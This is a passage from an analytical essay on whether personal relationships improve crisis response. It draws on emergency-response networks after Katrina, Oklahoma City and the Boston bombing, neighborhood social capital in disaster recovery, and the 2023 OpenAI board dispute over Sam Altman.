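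Personal ties were even closer in Oklahoma City, where a truck bomb destroyed much of a federal building on April 19, 1995, and killed 168 people. The mayor, the fire chief, the police chief and Bob Ricks, the senior FBI agent, met soon after the explosion and agreed that the fire chief would be in charge. Three of the four regularly played golf together. Ricks later warned that the FBI's habit of sending an outsider to take over could damage relationships that local agents had built.

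But the FBI soon replaced Ricks, and his successor, Weldon Kennedy, also deferred to the fire chief, so cooperation survived the departure of one of the four men. It also helped that the attorney general formally ordered the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which initially wanted to take control, to assist the local responders instead. The golf may have made the first meeting easier, but the arrangement did not depend on it for long.

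Friendship can also affect how much help an emergency gets. During a 1993 wildfire at Laguna Beach, California, a duty officer followed up his most important requests for equipment with calls to people he knew. According to a study that Moynihan cites, he got significantly more help than his counterparts at other fires, and he credited his relationships. But two other large fires were burning in the area, and a fire engine sent to Laguna Beach because of a friendly call was not available to fight them. The officer's success may therefore have helped his own department more than the region.

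### The Katrina network

Katrina struck Louisiana on August 29, 2005. Butts and colleagues mapped the response using 187 situation reports from 21 organizations, covering August 23 to September 5. They drew a link whenever two organizations did something substantive together, such as sharing information, lending staff or donating supplies.

| Date | Active organizations | Links | Organizations with no links |
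|---|---|---|---|
| August 24 | 13 | 1 | 85% |
| August 29 | 265 | 77 | 70% |
| September 1 | 489 | 224 | 62% |
| September 4 | 775 | 312 | 63% |
| September 5 | 719 | 264 | 66% |

Over the whole period, the network had 1,577 organizations but only 857 links, and 997 organizations had no recorded partner. After the first day, the share working alone stayed close to two-thirds even as hundreds more organizations joined. Butts and colleagues suggest that organizations weigh the benefits of working together against the effort it takes. Some that appeared to work alone may also have had partners that the reports did not mention.

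The Colorado Division of Emergency Management had the most links, 45, although Colorado is far from the Gulf Coast. It sent people experienced in hurricane relief and worked with other Colorado units that went to the disaster area. The American Red Cross had 41 links and FEMA had 30. The Red Cross also had by far the highest betweenness, more than twice FEMA's. The national plan then in force required it to connect voluntary groups, medical services and federal agencies, so at this level its formal role matched its actual position well.

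Other organizations became important because of the kind of damage that occurred. The US Department of Agriculture, for instance, connected FEMA and Colorado's emergency agency with animal rescue groups. It held this position because of its resources and responsibilities, and the network data don't show whether its staff already knew these partners.

The densest parts of the network largely matched existing institutional groupings. Butts and colleagues found clusters of state and local agencies in Alabama, Colorado, Florida, Georgia and Virginia, another of federal agencies, and another of humanitarian groups, many of which cared for animals. Organizations may have relied on partners from before the storm. But members of a cluster often did the same kind of work, so they also had a practical reason to cooperate once the storm arrived.

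The clusters may also partly reflect who wrote the reports. The 21 sources included the federal energy department, two animal welfare organizations, and an emergency agency from each of the five states. An Alabama agency, for example, will describe its dealings with other Alabama agencies in more detail than an outsider would. None of the sources was a Louisiana agency, so the network may be missing many contacts in the state where the response had its worst failures.

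The researchers tested for some of these problems and found that only five of the 20 best-connected organizations had supplied reports, and that each source described an average of 34 links between other organizations. The network is therefore more than a record of the sources' own contacts. But only 180 of the 1,577 organizations appeared in reports from more than one source, so there is little opportunity to check one account against another.

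### Failed coordination during Katrina

Katrina was the first major disaster after the Incident Command System became national policy, and responders never established a clear central command. Moynihan describes at least three separate federal commands. Senior Coast Guard officers refused to plan searches jointly with FEMA and state agencies, according to a House of Representatives report he quotes. State and local officials often bypassed the office that was supposed to coordinate help and took their requests to the general in charge of the military task force.

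Moynihan attributes part of this failure to missing relationships. In the 1990s, FEMA's director, James Lee Witt, tried to build close ties with state and local officials by preparing for disasters with them. After FEMA became part of the Department of Homeland Security, it lost responsibility for preparedness, and those ties weakened. FEMA had struggled for five years to pay for an exercise simulating a major hurricane in Louisiana, and it then delayed a follow-up workshop until shortly before Katrina because it could not find $15,000 for travel.

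Help between states went much better. Almost 50,000 members of the National Guard and 20,000 civilians came through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, an agreement that states had made before the storm. The compact already settled that the state receiving help would pay for it, so officials could use it whether or not they knew each other. States that sent help could also expect the same in return. In the network of Butts and colleagues, the compact had 27 links and the second-highest betweenness.

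Moynihan contrasts this with federal help, which agencies were legally required to give and could not expect to have returned in a similar way. Working together could also make relations worse. When Hurricane Wilma threatened Florida later that year, state officials made the governor incident commander so that no federal official could take the job. They had seen how federal agencies performed in Katrina and did not want to depend on them.

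Better relationships between officials might have helped in Louisiana, but it is hard to tell how much. Katrina affected 92,000 square miles and cut off more than three million telephone lines. Floods disabled New Orleans's city buses, and most of the potential drivers had already left. Within hours of the storm, FEMA's director promised Louisiana's governor 500 buses, but they didn't begin evacuating people from the Superdome until Thursday, about three days later. The delay is well documented, but there is no similar request between officials who knew each other well to compare it with.

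In the days just before the storm, Louisiana's emergency center held conference calls with local parishes, federal officials and the Red Cross. According to the House report, the participants appeared to have discussed the main decisions thoroughly. After Katrina hit, many parishes could no longer take part. The officials still knew each other at least as well as they had a few days earlier, so the loss of communications explains the change better than unfamiliarity does.

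Many agencies also had too few people. Louisiana's emergency office had about 45 employees, only about 15 of whom had emergency management experience. New Orleans's office had three employees and had gone through five directors since 1993. Such turnover makes it hard to separate the effects of weak relationships from those of weak organizations, because when a director leaves, the office also loses that director's contacts.

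Responders at the Pentagon and in Oklahoma City, where the response went well, had several advantages over those who responded to Katrina. They had strong relationships, a single site that they could reach, a limited set of tasks, and a local fire department that the attack had left intact. Because these advantages occurred together, comparing the three disasters cannot show which mattered most.

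### Planned and actual networks in Boston

A better test would use a record of the network made before the disaster. In *What Have We Learned since September 11, 2001?*, Hu, Knox and Kapucu (2014) studied the response to the Boston Marathon bombing of April 15, 2013, when two bombs near the finish line killed three people and wounded more than 260. They compared the network of organizations in formal emergency plans with the network that responded, using Boston's emergency operations plan, reports by responding agencies, and articles in The New York Times and the Boston Herald.

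Comparing a response plan with the links responders actually used can separate planned contacts from improvised ones. Suppose a plan links the police to the hospitals and the Red Cross, but after an explosion the police work with the hospitals and a nearby hotel. The hospital link was planned and used, the Red Cross link was planned but not used, and the hotel link was improvised. Preparation may have shaped the response if most of the links used were already in the plan, but the plan was probably less important if most were new.

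Hu and colleagues attribute the timely response to years of planning, frequent contact between organizations through training and exercises, and an integrated communication system. Comparing the planned network with the actual one is a stronger design than mapping the response alone, because the plan existed before the bombing. But a plan lists which organizations should work together and doesn't show which people know each other. Some links would also form without a plan, since police would contact hospitals after any bombing. Even a match between the two networks would not show that the response was faster, which would require comparing response times with those of a similar city that had prepared less.

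For *Why Was Boston Strong?* (2014), Leonard, Cole and colleagues interviewed senior leaders of the police, medical and emergency agencies. They found that these commanders had built personal as well as institutional relationships over years of planning for public events. The commanders cooperated well after the bombing. Officers on the street, who suddenly had to work with people from other agencies, had much more trouble.

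Police confronted the two suspects in a shootout in Watertown on Thursday night and captured the survivor on Friday. Many officers had gone there on their own initiative, and too many were acting without a common leader. This was dangerous because parked police vehicles could block the way for others, and officers from several agencies had no agreed way to control who could shoot and in which direction.

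As at the Pentagon, responders who knew each other better coordinated better within the same emergency. But the commanders also had more time to think than officers facing gunfire, and more experience with the national command procedures. Most of the evidence comes from the commanders, who may have been inclined to credit their own relationships. Leonard and colleagues recommended that officers learn to look for a leader at the scene, even one from another agency, and stressed the value of common procedures for people who have never met. They did not conclude that every officer needed to know the others in advance.

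Boston also had too few rested commanders. By Friday evening many commanders had been awake for 36 hours or more, and their deputies were just as busy. The main problem was a shortage of trained leaders, but close relationships among senior commanders may make such a shortage worse. If cooperation depends on a few people who trust one another, it becomes harder when one of them goes home to sleep.

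### Old ties and new roles

The studies differ in what they can show about earlier relationships and about speed.

| Study | Evidence of earlier ties | Evidence of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Petrescu-Prahova and Butts, World Trade Center | Formal roles only | None |
| Butts and colleagues, Katrina | Shared institutions | None, only daily changes in structure |
| Moynihan, several emergencies | Accounts by participants | Times of some events, with no matched comparison |
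| Hu and colleagues, Boston | Links in written plans | A judgment that the response was timely |
| Leonard and colleagues, Boston | Interviews with commanders | Accounts by participants |

The Pentagon and Boston comparisons provide the strongest evidence that the response relied on prior ties, because both hold the disaster constant. Katrina best supports the view that ties formed where there was work to do, since hundreds of organizations joined within days and the Department of Agriculture became a connector because animals needed rescuing. The radio study is compatible with both explanations, because the need to evacuate probably determined who took charge, but the people who followed were mostly colleagues.

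The evidence suggests that responders worked mainly within groups that already existed, while the situation determined which members became central. This would limit the benefit of introducing a few chosen leaders to one another, since someone else may end up coordinating the response. Helping more of the ordinary staff get to know one another would be safer, though more expensive. Petrescu-Prahova and Butts similarly warn against reserving radio capacity for people with official coordinating roles, because those who need it most may not have such a role.

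A direct test would need radio recordings of the same staff on ordinary days and during a disaster. Researchers could use the ordinary recordings to identify pairs of people who regularly spoke to each other. They could then measure how long each request during the disaster took to get an answer, and compare familiar pairs with unfamiliar pairs making similar requests on the same channel.

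## Neighborhood ties and recovery from earthquakes, tsunamis and floods

Neighborhoods are often better documented than the emergency workers of September 11. Police files and censuses may describe a neighborhood both before and after a disaster, whereas no recordings show which of those workers talked to one another on ordinary days before the attacks. Seven months before a tsunami struck one Japanese city, researchers had asked older residents how often they met their friends.

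### Tokyo, Kobe, Tamil Nadu and New Orleans

The political scientist Daniel Aldrich moved to New Orleans in July 2005. In Heinberg's interview *Social capital and community resilience* (2026), he recalls that six weeks later a neighbor who knew the Gulf Coast warned his family to leave before Hurricane Katrina. They had known the neighbor for six weeks at most, and the warning helped get them out before eleven feet of water flooded the neighborhood and destroyed what they had left behind.

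Aldrich's book *Building Resilience* examines recovery in four disaster areas. He told Heinberg that he had collected data on 225 neighborhoods and villages:

- 40 neighborhoods in Tokyo after the earthquake of 1923
- nine wards in Kobe after the earthquake of 1995
- some 60 villages in southeast India after the tsunami of 2004, where he also had 1,600 survey responses
- 115 zip codes in New Orleans after Katrina

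His models controlled for the usual explanations, such as wealth, population density, damage and aid. He reports that measures of social capital predicted recovery better than these factors did.

Aldrich (2012), in *Social Capital in Post Disaster Recovery*, gives the most detail about Tokyo. He used the number of demonstrations in each neighborhood, taken from police records, and turnout in municipal elections as signs that residents could act together. His controls included the share of residents who had died, the number of factory workers, crime, and lending by pawnbrokers, an important source of credit. He then used propensity score matching to compare neighborhoods whose other characteristics made them about equally likely to have many demonstrations. Population return was 2 percent higher in neighborhoods with more demonstrations than average. Higher voter turnout was also associated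 with much faster population growth.

An effect of 2 percent is small, and recovery may have raised turnout instead of the other way around. Japan gave all men the vote only in 1925, so these elections took place after the earthquake, and people who had already rebuilt their homes may have been more likely to vote. Population growth also includes newcomers, who had no old ties to the neighborhood.

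Comparing residents within one New Orleans neighborhood avoids some of the differences between places. By spring 2007, more than 90 percent of the Vietnamese American residents of Village de L'Est had returned, but fewer than half of the African American residents had. Father Vien Nguyen and other leaders of the Mary Queen of Vietnam church had driven to shelters in three states to find their parishioners and coordinated the return by radio. The church was there before Hurricane Katrina, and it is hard to see who else would have organized such a search. But the two groups may also have differed in savings, insurance or home ownership, and the return rates are not adjusted for these differences.

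### Population and jobs in Kobe

Aldrich's *The power of people* (2011) examined how well Kobe's nine wards regained their population. According to Shimada's *A Quantitative Study of Social Capital in the Tertiary Sector of Kobe*, Aldrich measured social capital by the number of nonprofit organizations created per resident, and found that it predicted recovery more strongly than anything else he tested. But if residents founded many of these organizations after the earthquake, the organizations may have been part of the recovery rather than its cause.

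Shimada studied the growth of service jobs in the same wards between 1995 and 2010. He used the share of three-generation households as a proxy for bonding ties and a low crime rate as a proxy for bridging ties. Both were associated with faster job growth, although the result for crime was statistically significant in only three of five models.

In both studies, wards with more social capital did better, but Shimada's does not independently confirm Aldrich's because both rely on the same nine wards. Shimada's regressions also have only 18 to 27 observations. Their measures of social capital have little in common. Shimada used crime as a measure of social capital, whereas Aldrich controlled for crime as a separate influence in his Tokyo study.

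Shimada's reported regressions also include no measure of damage, though almost 1 percent of residents died in the worst-hit wards and only 0.005 percent in the two safest. Government policy could also explain the new jobs. In 1998 the city started a center for biomedical companies, and it attracted more than 220 firms.

Yasui's study of two neighborhoods in Kobe's Nagata ward, summarized by Aldrich, is better evidence that the ties came first. Mano and Mikura both had aging residents, narrow streets and old wooden houses. Mano's residents had organized campaigns against pollution decades before the earthquake, while Mikura's could hardly remember any community projects. When fires broke out and the hydrants had too little pressure, people in Mano formed a line and passed buckets of water. In Mikura, Yasui writes, residents "passively watched as their homes burnt to ashes". Two neighborhoods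 are a small sample, and the fires in Mikura may have been harder to fight, but the recovery cannot have produced Mano's history of cooperation.

### Deaths in the 2011 tsunami

Aldrich (2015) reports in *Social capital drives resilience* that an early study of more than 130 communities hit by the March 2011 tsunami found fewer deaths where people had more trust and better ties. Ye and Aldrich repeated the test on 561 flooded neighborhoods, using their index of cultural centers, nonprofit organizations and public facilities. They controlled for factors including wave and seawall height, the distance from the sea to the nearest mountain, and the number of people living alone.

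On average, 2.3 percent of a neighborhood's residents died. A one-point rise in the index was associated with a death rate 0.26 percentage points lower, which means three or four fewer deaths in a neighborhood of average size. The benefit was largest in the 132 neighborhoods with the lowest levels of education and occupation, where the reduction was 0.68 percentage points greater than in the middle group. There was no such benefit in better-off neighborhoods. Ye and Aldrich suggest that residents of poorer places had more reason to help one another before the tsunami.

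They also report that social capital reduced deaths only among people aged 65 and older, but a mistake in the units may explain this. The average death rates in their data are 4.629 for older people and 0.013 for younger people. Older people made up about 30 percent of residents, so if both figures were percentages, the overall rate would be about 1.4 percent. The reported overall rate of 2.3 percent makes sense only if the younger group's figure is a fraction, equal to 1.3 percent. Yet the difference between the groups in the regression is 4.616 points, exactly 4.629 minus 0.013. The regression therefore seems to mix percentages with fractions, which would make any benefit to younger people look a hundred times too small. Older people may still have benefited more, since fewer of them could flee alone, but the regression does not show that younger people gained nothing.

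Death rates were higher in neighborhoods where more of the residents had lived there for at least five years. This result also fits poorly with the idea that knowing one's neighbors saved lives, because these residents had had longer to get to know one another. The index may also reflect something other than friendship. The highest figure in the data, 45 cultural centers per 1,000 residents, comes from a hamlet of 22 people with one center. A center could also have saved people simply by giving them somewhere to go. Ye and Aldrich acknowledge that a few other studies, including one of older coastal residents by Aida and colleagues, suggest that social ties did not always help.

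### Surveys taken before the tsunami

Asking people about their friendships before a disaster avoids two problems with asking survivors afterward. Someone who has become depressed may remember the neighbors as less helpful than they were. The disaster may also have scattered a person's friends, so that having few ties is a result of heavy losses rather than a cause of slow recovery.

In August 2010, researchers studying healthy aging sent a questionnaire to all 8,576 residents aged 65 or older in Iwanuma, a city some 80 kilometers from the epicenter of the March 2011 earthquake. According to *Disaster-related home loss, mental health, and risk of cognitive disability*, 4,957 replied. The tsunami flooded nearly half the city seven months later, so by chance the researchers had answers from before the disaster. In October 2013 they contacted the 4,380 surviving respondents who were still eligible,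 and 3,567 answered again.

*Pre-disaster social support is protective for onset of post-disaster depression* used these surveys to follow 2,293 people. Those who had given and received emotional and practical help before the tsunami were 30 percent less likely to develop symptoms of depression afterwards (relative risk 0.70, 95 percent confidence interval 0.56 to 0.88). The support came before the symptoms, but people with good friends might also have been less likely to become depressed over three years without a disaster, so this result alone does not show that support matters more in a disaster.

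Among people who suffered damage, the relative risk of depression was 1.34 (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.74) for those who had given and received support before the disaster and 1.70 (1.03 to 2.76) for those who had not. The difference is in the expected direction, but the intervals overlap so much that it could be due to chance.

In *Residential relocation and change in social capital*, Hikichi, Sawada and colleagues (2017) also used the Iwanuma surveys to measure how losing a home changed people's ties. Of the 3,421 people they studied, 79 moved into temporary housing with their communities, while 96 moved individually, through a housing lottery or by finding their own accommodation. Socializing and participation in clubs increased among those who moved as a group and declined among those who moved individually. In a smaller sample limited to the flooded area, only the increase was statistically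 significant. People who moved individually also came to trust their neighbors less and feel less attached to their community.

The survivors had chosen whether to move with their neighbors or separately, so those who moved together may already have been more sociable. Hikichi and colleagues compared each person's answers with the same person's earlier ones, which removes the effect of lasting differences in personality, but not of changes such as an illness that made someone want to live near a son or daughter. Their results still give good reason to doubt studies that measure ties only after a disaster. Researchers who began surveying in 2013 would have found people living alone among strangers and could easily have mistaken their isolation for a lifelong habit.

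About four in ten residents did not answer the early questionnaire, and the most isolated may have been the least likely to reply. The follow-up could include only survivors, so it could not show whether knowing one's neighbors had helped people escape. Better mental health is also only one part of recovery.

### The community center in Ofunato

If ties do help, a city might try to create them. In 2013, older residents of Ofunato, another city that the tsunami hit, began running a community center called Ibasho, which had a café, a library and help with homework and home repairs. In *Social capital building interventions and self-reported post-disaster recovery in Ofunato, Japan*, Lee, Aldrich and colleagues (2022) analyzed an autumn 2014 survey of about 1,140 residents, only 114 of whom had visited the center.

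| | Visitors | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a voluntary organization | 70% | 55% |
| Average years of residence | 32 | 26 |
| Trust in neighbors (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.54 |
| Reported recovery of own family (0 to 4) | 2.81 | 2.57 |
| Reported recovery of neighborhood (0 to 4) | 2.57 | 2.50 |

The survey measured visits on a seven-step scale from "never" to "daily". Each step up was associated with 18 percent higher odds of reporting better family recovery and 14 percent higher odds of reporting better neighborhood recovery. For someone with an even chance of reporting at least some family progress, the 18 percent increase in odds would raise that chance to about 54 percent.

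The main difficulty is that visitors chose to come to the café. As the table shows, they were already more active, or at least had lived in the area longer, and people whose families were recovering well may have had more time to visit. Lee and colleagues tried to correct for this, first by giving more weight to visitors and non-visitors who resembled the other group, and then by comparing only closely matched people. The result for families remained with both methods, but the result for neighborhoods disappeared with the weighting. Neither method can correct for differences that the survey did not measure. The survey also measured recovery only through residents' own reports, and someone who enjoys the café may give a more positive answer.

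*Building social capital with elders' leadership through a community hub "Ibasho" in the Philippines and Nepal* found signs of the same problem at similar centers, where people who already knew many others were more likely to join. Participants had more friends or more people to talk to, but some of these differences disappeared when the researchers compared people's answers with their own earlier ones. The centers still seem to have helped somewhat, but a city would learn more by opening several in random order and comparing neighborhoods that have a center with those still waiting for one.

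Ofunato's center opened two years after the tsunami, so it provides little evidence about ties formed before a disaster. It does suggest that when recovery takes years, people can form useful relationships after the emergency has begun.

### Neighbors in the evacuation, officials in the rebuilding

Aldrich told Heinberg that many people along the Japanese coast stayed where they were when the sirens sounded, and that those who left often did so because a friend or neighbor urged them to or came to the door. Neighbors gave people a reason to take the siren seriously and helped those who could not walk far to escape. Neither a relative in Tokyo nor a helpful official could have done this in 40 minutes.

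Neighbors can lend each other a power tool or a spare room, but rebuilding also requires things they cannot provide, such as electricity. One New Orleans neighborhood needed 500 signatures to persuade the utility to restore its power. Residents drew on their ties to one another to collect more than 1,000 in a day, and the power came back once the utility accepted them.

In a study that Aldrich summarizes, Minamoto surveyed 187 households in eastern Sri Lanka after the 2004 tsunami. Connections to national and international aid organizations were critical for getting food, water, shelter and schooling. Trust within local organizations was associated with better recovery of people's livelihoods, but strong family ties were sometimes associated with a more negative view of the recovery. Minamoto asked about changes in people's networks during reconstruction, so some of the useful contacts may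 have been with aid workers whom people met only after the tsunami.

Aldrich told Heinberg that in Tamil Nadu, survivors with ties to aid organizations and to authorities outside their village received roughly twice as much aid as those who could rely only on the government. Regular attendance at weddings and funerals also predicted how much aid a person could obtain. Both findings concern aid rather than recovery itself. If aid was limited, some of what well-connected survivors gained came at the expense of others.

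### Exclusion by close-knit communities

In Tamil Nadu's fishing villages, caste councils and associations organized much of the recovery. They worked well for members but were, Aldrich told Heinberg, "a wall to the people outside". An aid organization that delivered everything through a village's council would have reached many families quickly but missed those the council did not represent. Aldrich therefore recommends helping people on the margins build their own contacts with aid organizations and officials.

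Neighborhoods in New Orleans were in conflict over where the city should put trailers for people who had lost their homes, because few residents wanted them nearby. Aldrich and colleagues (2018) found that communities with more social capital used their ties to keep the trailers out, and that this opposition slowed recovery. Each of these neighborhoods may have recovered faster while the city as a whole recovered more slowly. If so, researchers comparing neighborhoods would conclude that social capital had helped recovery.

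Residents of Village de L'Est used the same ties to close a landfill that the city had reopened for storm debris. They had good reason, since the site was reportedly unsafe, but the debris still had to go somewhere, and a less organized neighborhood would have found it harder to refuse it.

After the 1923 earthquake in Tokyo, neighborhood solidarity helped residents rebuild, but in the first days it also contributed, along with rumors, to mob violence against Korean residents.

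Close ties can also concentrate grief. *Social capital and community resilience in disaster contexts* (2026) describes a flood in Salgar, Colombia, that hit an area where many neighbors were related. One survivor lost 11 family members. The people who would normally have comforted one another were all in mourning, but they still supported one another a great deal.

### From neighborhoods to leaders and organizations

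The siren in Japan is probably the closest parallel to a crisis among officials. Governments and companies are also slow to act on some alarms, and a call from someone they trust might persuade them sooner. But a central bank or a fire department has duty officers, a known telephone number and staff who can check the warning, whereas nobody is assigned to warn an older person who lives alone. Officials therefore rely less on friends than neighbors do, and personal ties probably help them less.

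Neighbors fleeing a tsunami also share a goal, unlike Khrushchev and Kennedy or two banks competing for the same rescue. More frequent contact may make people more willing to help a neighbor reach high ground, but it would not necessarily lead a rival government to reveal where its missiles are.

The shift from neighbors to officials as a disaster goes on also has a parallel in other kinds of crisis. A fire chief with minutes to act can use only the contacts he already has, while central bankers who take three months to open a swap line have time to make new ones. So the naval chiefs' warning that nobody can surge trust is more plausible for the first hours of an emergency than for the years that follow.

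Exclusion seems to carry over most directly to other kinds of crisis, because it can happen wherever a resource is scarce and some people can influence where it goes. People outside the caste councils were in a similar position to India's central bank, whose governor was not part of the circle that dined in Basel. In both cases, studying only the insiders would overstate how much the relationships helped people overall.

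We can infer almost nothing about leaders from the size of these effects. A death rate 0.26 points lower is an average over hundreds of neighborhoods, whereas a handful of officials may face one crisis of a particular kind in their careers. Researchers could copy the timing of the Iwanuma survey by asking crisis officials every year whom they know in other agencies and how often they speak, then keeping the answers until an emergency occurs. They would then not have to rely on anyone's memory to establish who had been friends before it.

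## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and on the night of November 21 it took him back. The directors had legal authority over the company but little support among the people who would have to carry on without him. Altman had worked for years with the staff and with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. But both also stood to lose a great deal of money if OpenAI fell apart, so they might have backed him without any personal loyalty. Texts and testimony from a later lawsuit help distinguish between the two explanations.

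### From Friday noon to Tuesday night

OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Its six directors were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that the directors did not need Microsoft's consent.

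The Pacific times below come from GeekWire, which examined more than 200 court documents.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday night | The directors tell Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about their decision. She will be interim chief executive. |
| Friday, shortly before noon | Murati calls Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman hears the news. |
| Friday, noon | The board dismisses Altman and announces it. It also removes Brockman as a director, and he quits the company within hours. |
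| Saturday, 7:42 a.m. | Nadella texts Altman, and soon adds that he has "one idea." |
| Saturday, 8:25 p.m. | Nadella tells Altman that Microsoft is ready to set up a subsidiary to support him. |
| Sunday | Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, replaces Murati. That night Nadella publicly offers to hire Altman and key colleagues. |
| Tuesday | Altman discusses possible new directors with Microsoft by text. Late that night OpenAI announces his return. |

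Within days of the dismissal, more than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft.

Much of the later evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the jury found he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. The verdict did not settle whether the directors were right about Altman. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, while OpenAI's lawyers asked questions that made the directors look careless.

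### Relationships on each side

| Relationship | Before the crisis | During the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman | Co-founders in 2015 | Brockman quit in protest |
| Altman and Nadella | Dealings since 2016 | Microsoft offered Altman's team jobs |
| Sutskever and Murati | Colleagues since 2018 | She had supplied evidence against Altman, but worked for his return |
| Sutskever, Toner and McCauley | Infrequent contact | They voted together, then disagreed |
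| The directors and Nadella | Little sign of a relationship | He got no clear answers from them |
| Toner and Anthropic's leaders | Possibly a mutual acquaintance | A brief discussion of a merger |

Altman's relationship with Microsoft predated the crisis and probably saved time. Microsoft had the papers for its new subsidiary ready about 32 hours after he was dismissed, and Nadella could text him the plan directly.

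Microsoft had not always helped Altman when he asked. In August 2017 he asked Nadella for far more computing power, and Microsoft refused because of the cost. Early the next year, a Microsoft executive told Altman that he was struggling to find anyone inside the company to back a bigger deal. Altman and Nadella already knew each other then, though less well than in 2023, when Microsoft also had $13 billion at stake and relied on OpenAI's technology. Nadella testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Knowing Altman helped Nadella move quickly, but Microsoft would probably have wanted to keep the team anyway.

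Altman could also appeal to employees directly. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling staff to say there had been "an evil coup." On the directors' side, Sutskever had been at OpenAI since its founding and knew many of the same people, but he badly misjudged how they would react. In his October 2025 deposition, parts of which appear in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way."

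The same testimony suggests that Altman's friendships with directors had earlier kept the board from seriously considering his dismissal. Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam."

The directors who dismissed Altman did not know one another well. Sutskever said he had rarely dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023, and at one point he had supported removing Toner from the board over an article she had written. At the trial, Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). The directors' weak ties evidently did not prevent them from agreeing to dismiss him, but they soon disagreed about what to do afterwards.

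Neither side seems to have relied on regulators. OpenAI's published summary of a later review by the law firm WilmerHale does not mention any appeal to them. A friendly regulator could have confirmed that the board had the right to dismiss Altman, as WilmerHale did, but could not have made employees stay.

### The call with Anthropic

On the weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed a possible way out of the crisis with Anthropic's leaders, a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Anthropic's co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei had previously worked at OpenAI. During Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer suggested another connection through Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization with which both Toner and Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had been associated.

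Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made contact first. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive of a merger than he was, and that Toner was the most supportive. According to Marketing AI Institute, Toner denied that she had brought about the call and that the other directors had favored a merger. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reports that Sutskever confirmed at the 2026 trial that the discussion took place, but this does not settle who was right about the directors' views.

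The call shows that the directors could reach a rival company's leaders within a day or two, whoever arranged it. Sutskever said the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which he could not identify. Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it an effective veto over any merger, according to GeekWire. That veto may have been one of the obstacles, and good contacts at Anthropic could not have removed it.

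### How the directors lost their allies

Murati was the directors' most useful contact among the executives. Sutskever had collected screenshots, most likely at D'Angelo's request, for a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying." Most of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever believed what she told him and did not check it with other people named in the memo, because it "didn't occur" to him. His trust in her saved him time but left much of his case unverified. He later said that nothing he had learned since had changed his view, but that he now understood how important firsthand knowledge was.

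Murati still had complaints about Altman years later. In recorded testimony played at the trial, she said he told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos," according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Yet *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that she led the effort to reinstate him while she was interim chief executive. She may have agreed with the directors about Altman's faults and still thought that dismissing him would do more damage. The directors had little time to find out what she thought, because they gave her less than a day's notice.

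The directors then replaced Murati with Shear, who threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing. Shear had been in the first group of start-up founders at Y Combinator, which Altman later ran, so the two may already have known each other, and that may have made Shear more sympathetic to Altman. But he had only just joined OpenAI, so he probably didn't make the demand out of loyalty to its staff or to protect his own shares. He might have continued to support the board if it had explained its decision more fully.

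The board said publicly only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board," which had made its work harder. The directors had a long memo with examples, but they let others guess at their reasons. Nadella testified that he never got a more specific explanation, though he spoke with directors. By Sunday morning Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was telling colleagues that the crisis resulted from Sutskever's disagreements with Altman, according to Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026).

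They may have been cautious because the screenshots could have identified Murati as a source. Sutskever had been so worried about leaks that he sent the memo in a form that would disappear. Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner also said a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her.

Finally, the directors lost Sutskever's support. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission, but he strongly disagreed. He voted to reinstate Altman and later called it "a Hail Mary" to save the company. He denied having worried about his shares that weekend. They were worth about $5 billion by November 2025, so he had a financial reason to want OpenAI to survive, whether or not it influenced him.

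### Too little support or too much money

WilmerHale's findings support the view that the board failed because it had not prepared adequately. The directors acted on a shortened timetable, gave key stakeholders no advance notice, and did not investigate fully or let Altman respond. They did not expect to destabilize the company. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

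The memo even suggested people for the directors to talk to, but Sutskever did not recall discussing that suggestion with them. One section claimed that Altman had told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Pachocki was among the first to resign after Altman's dismissal. If the directors had spoken to him beforehand, they might have won him over, or at least learned that he would leave.

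But the directors could not have consulted many people without Altman finding out. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear." Building support in the weeks before the dismissal might therefore have prevented it. It would have been safer to get to know executives and Microsoft long before the directors had any plan to act, when a lunch with Nadella would not have looked suspicious.

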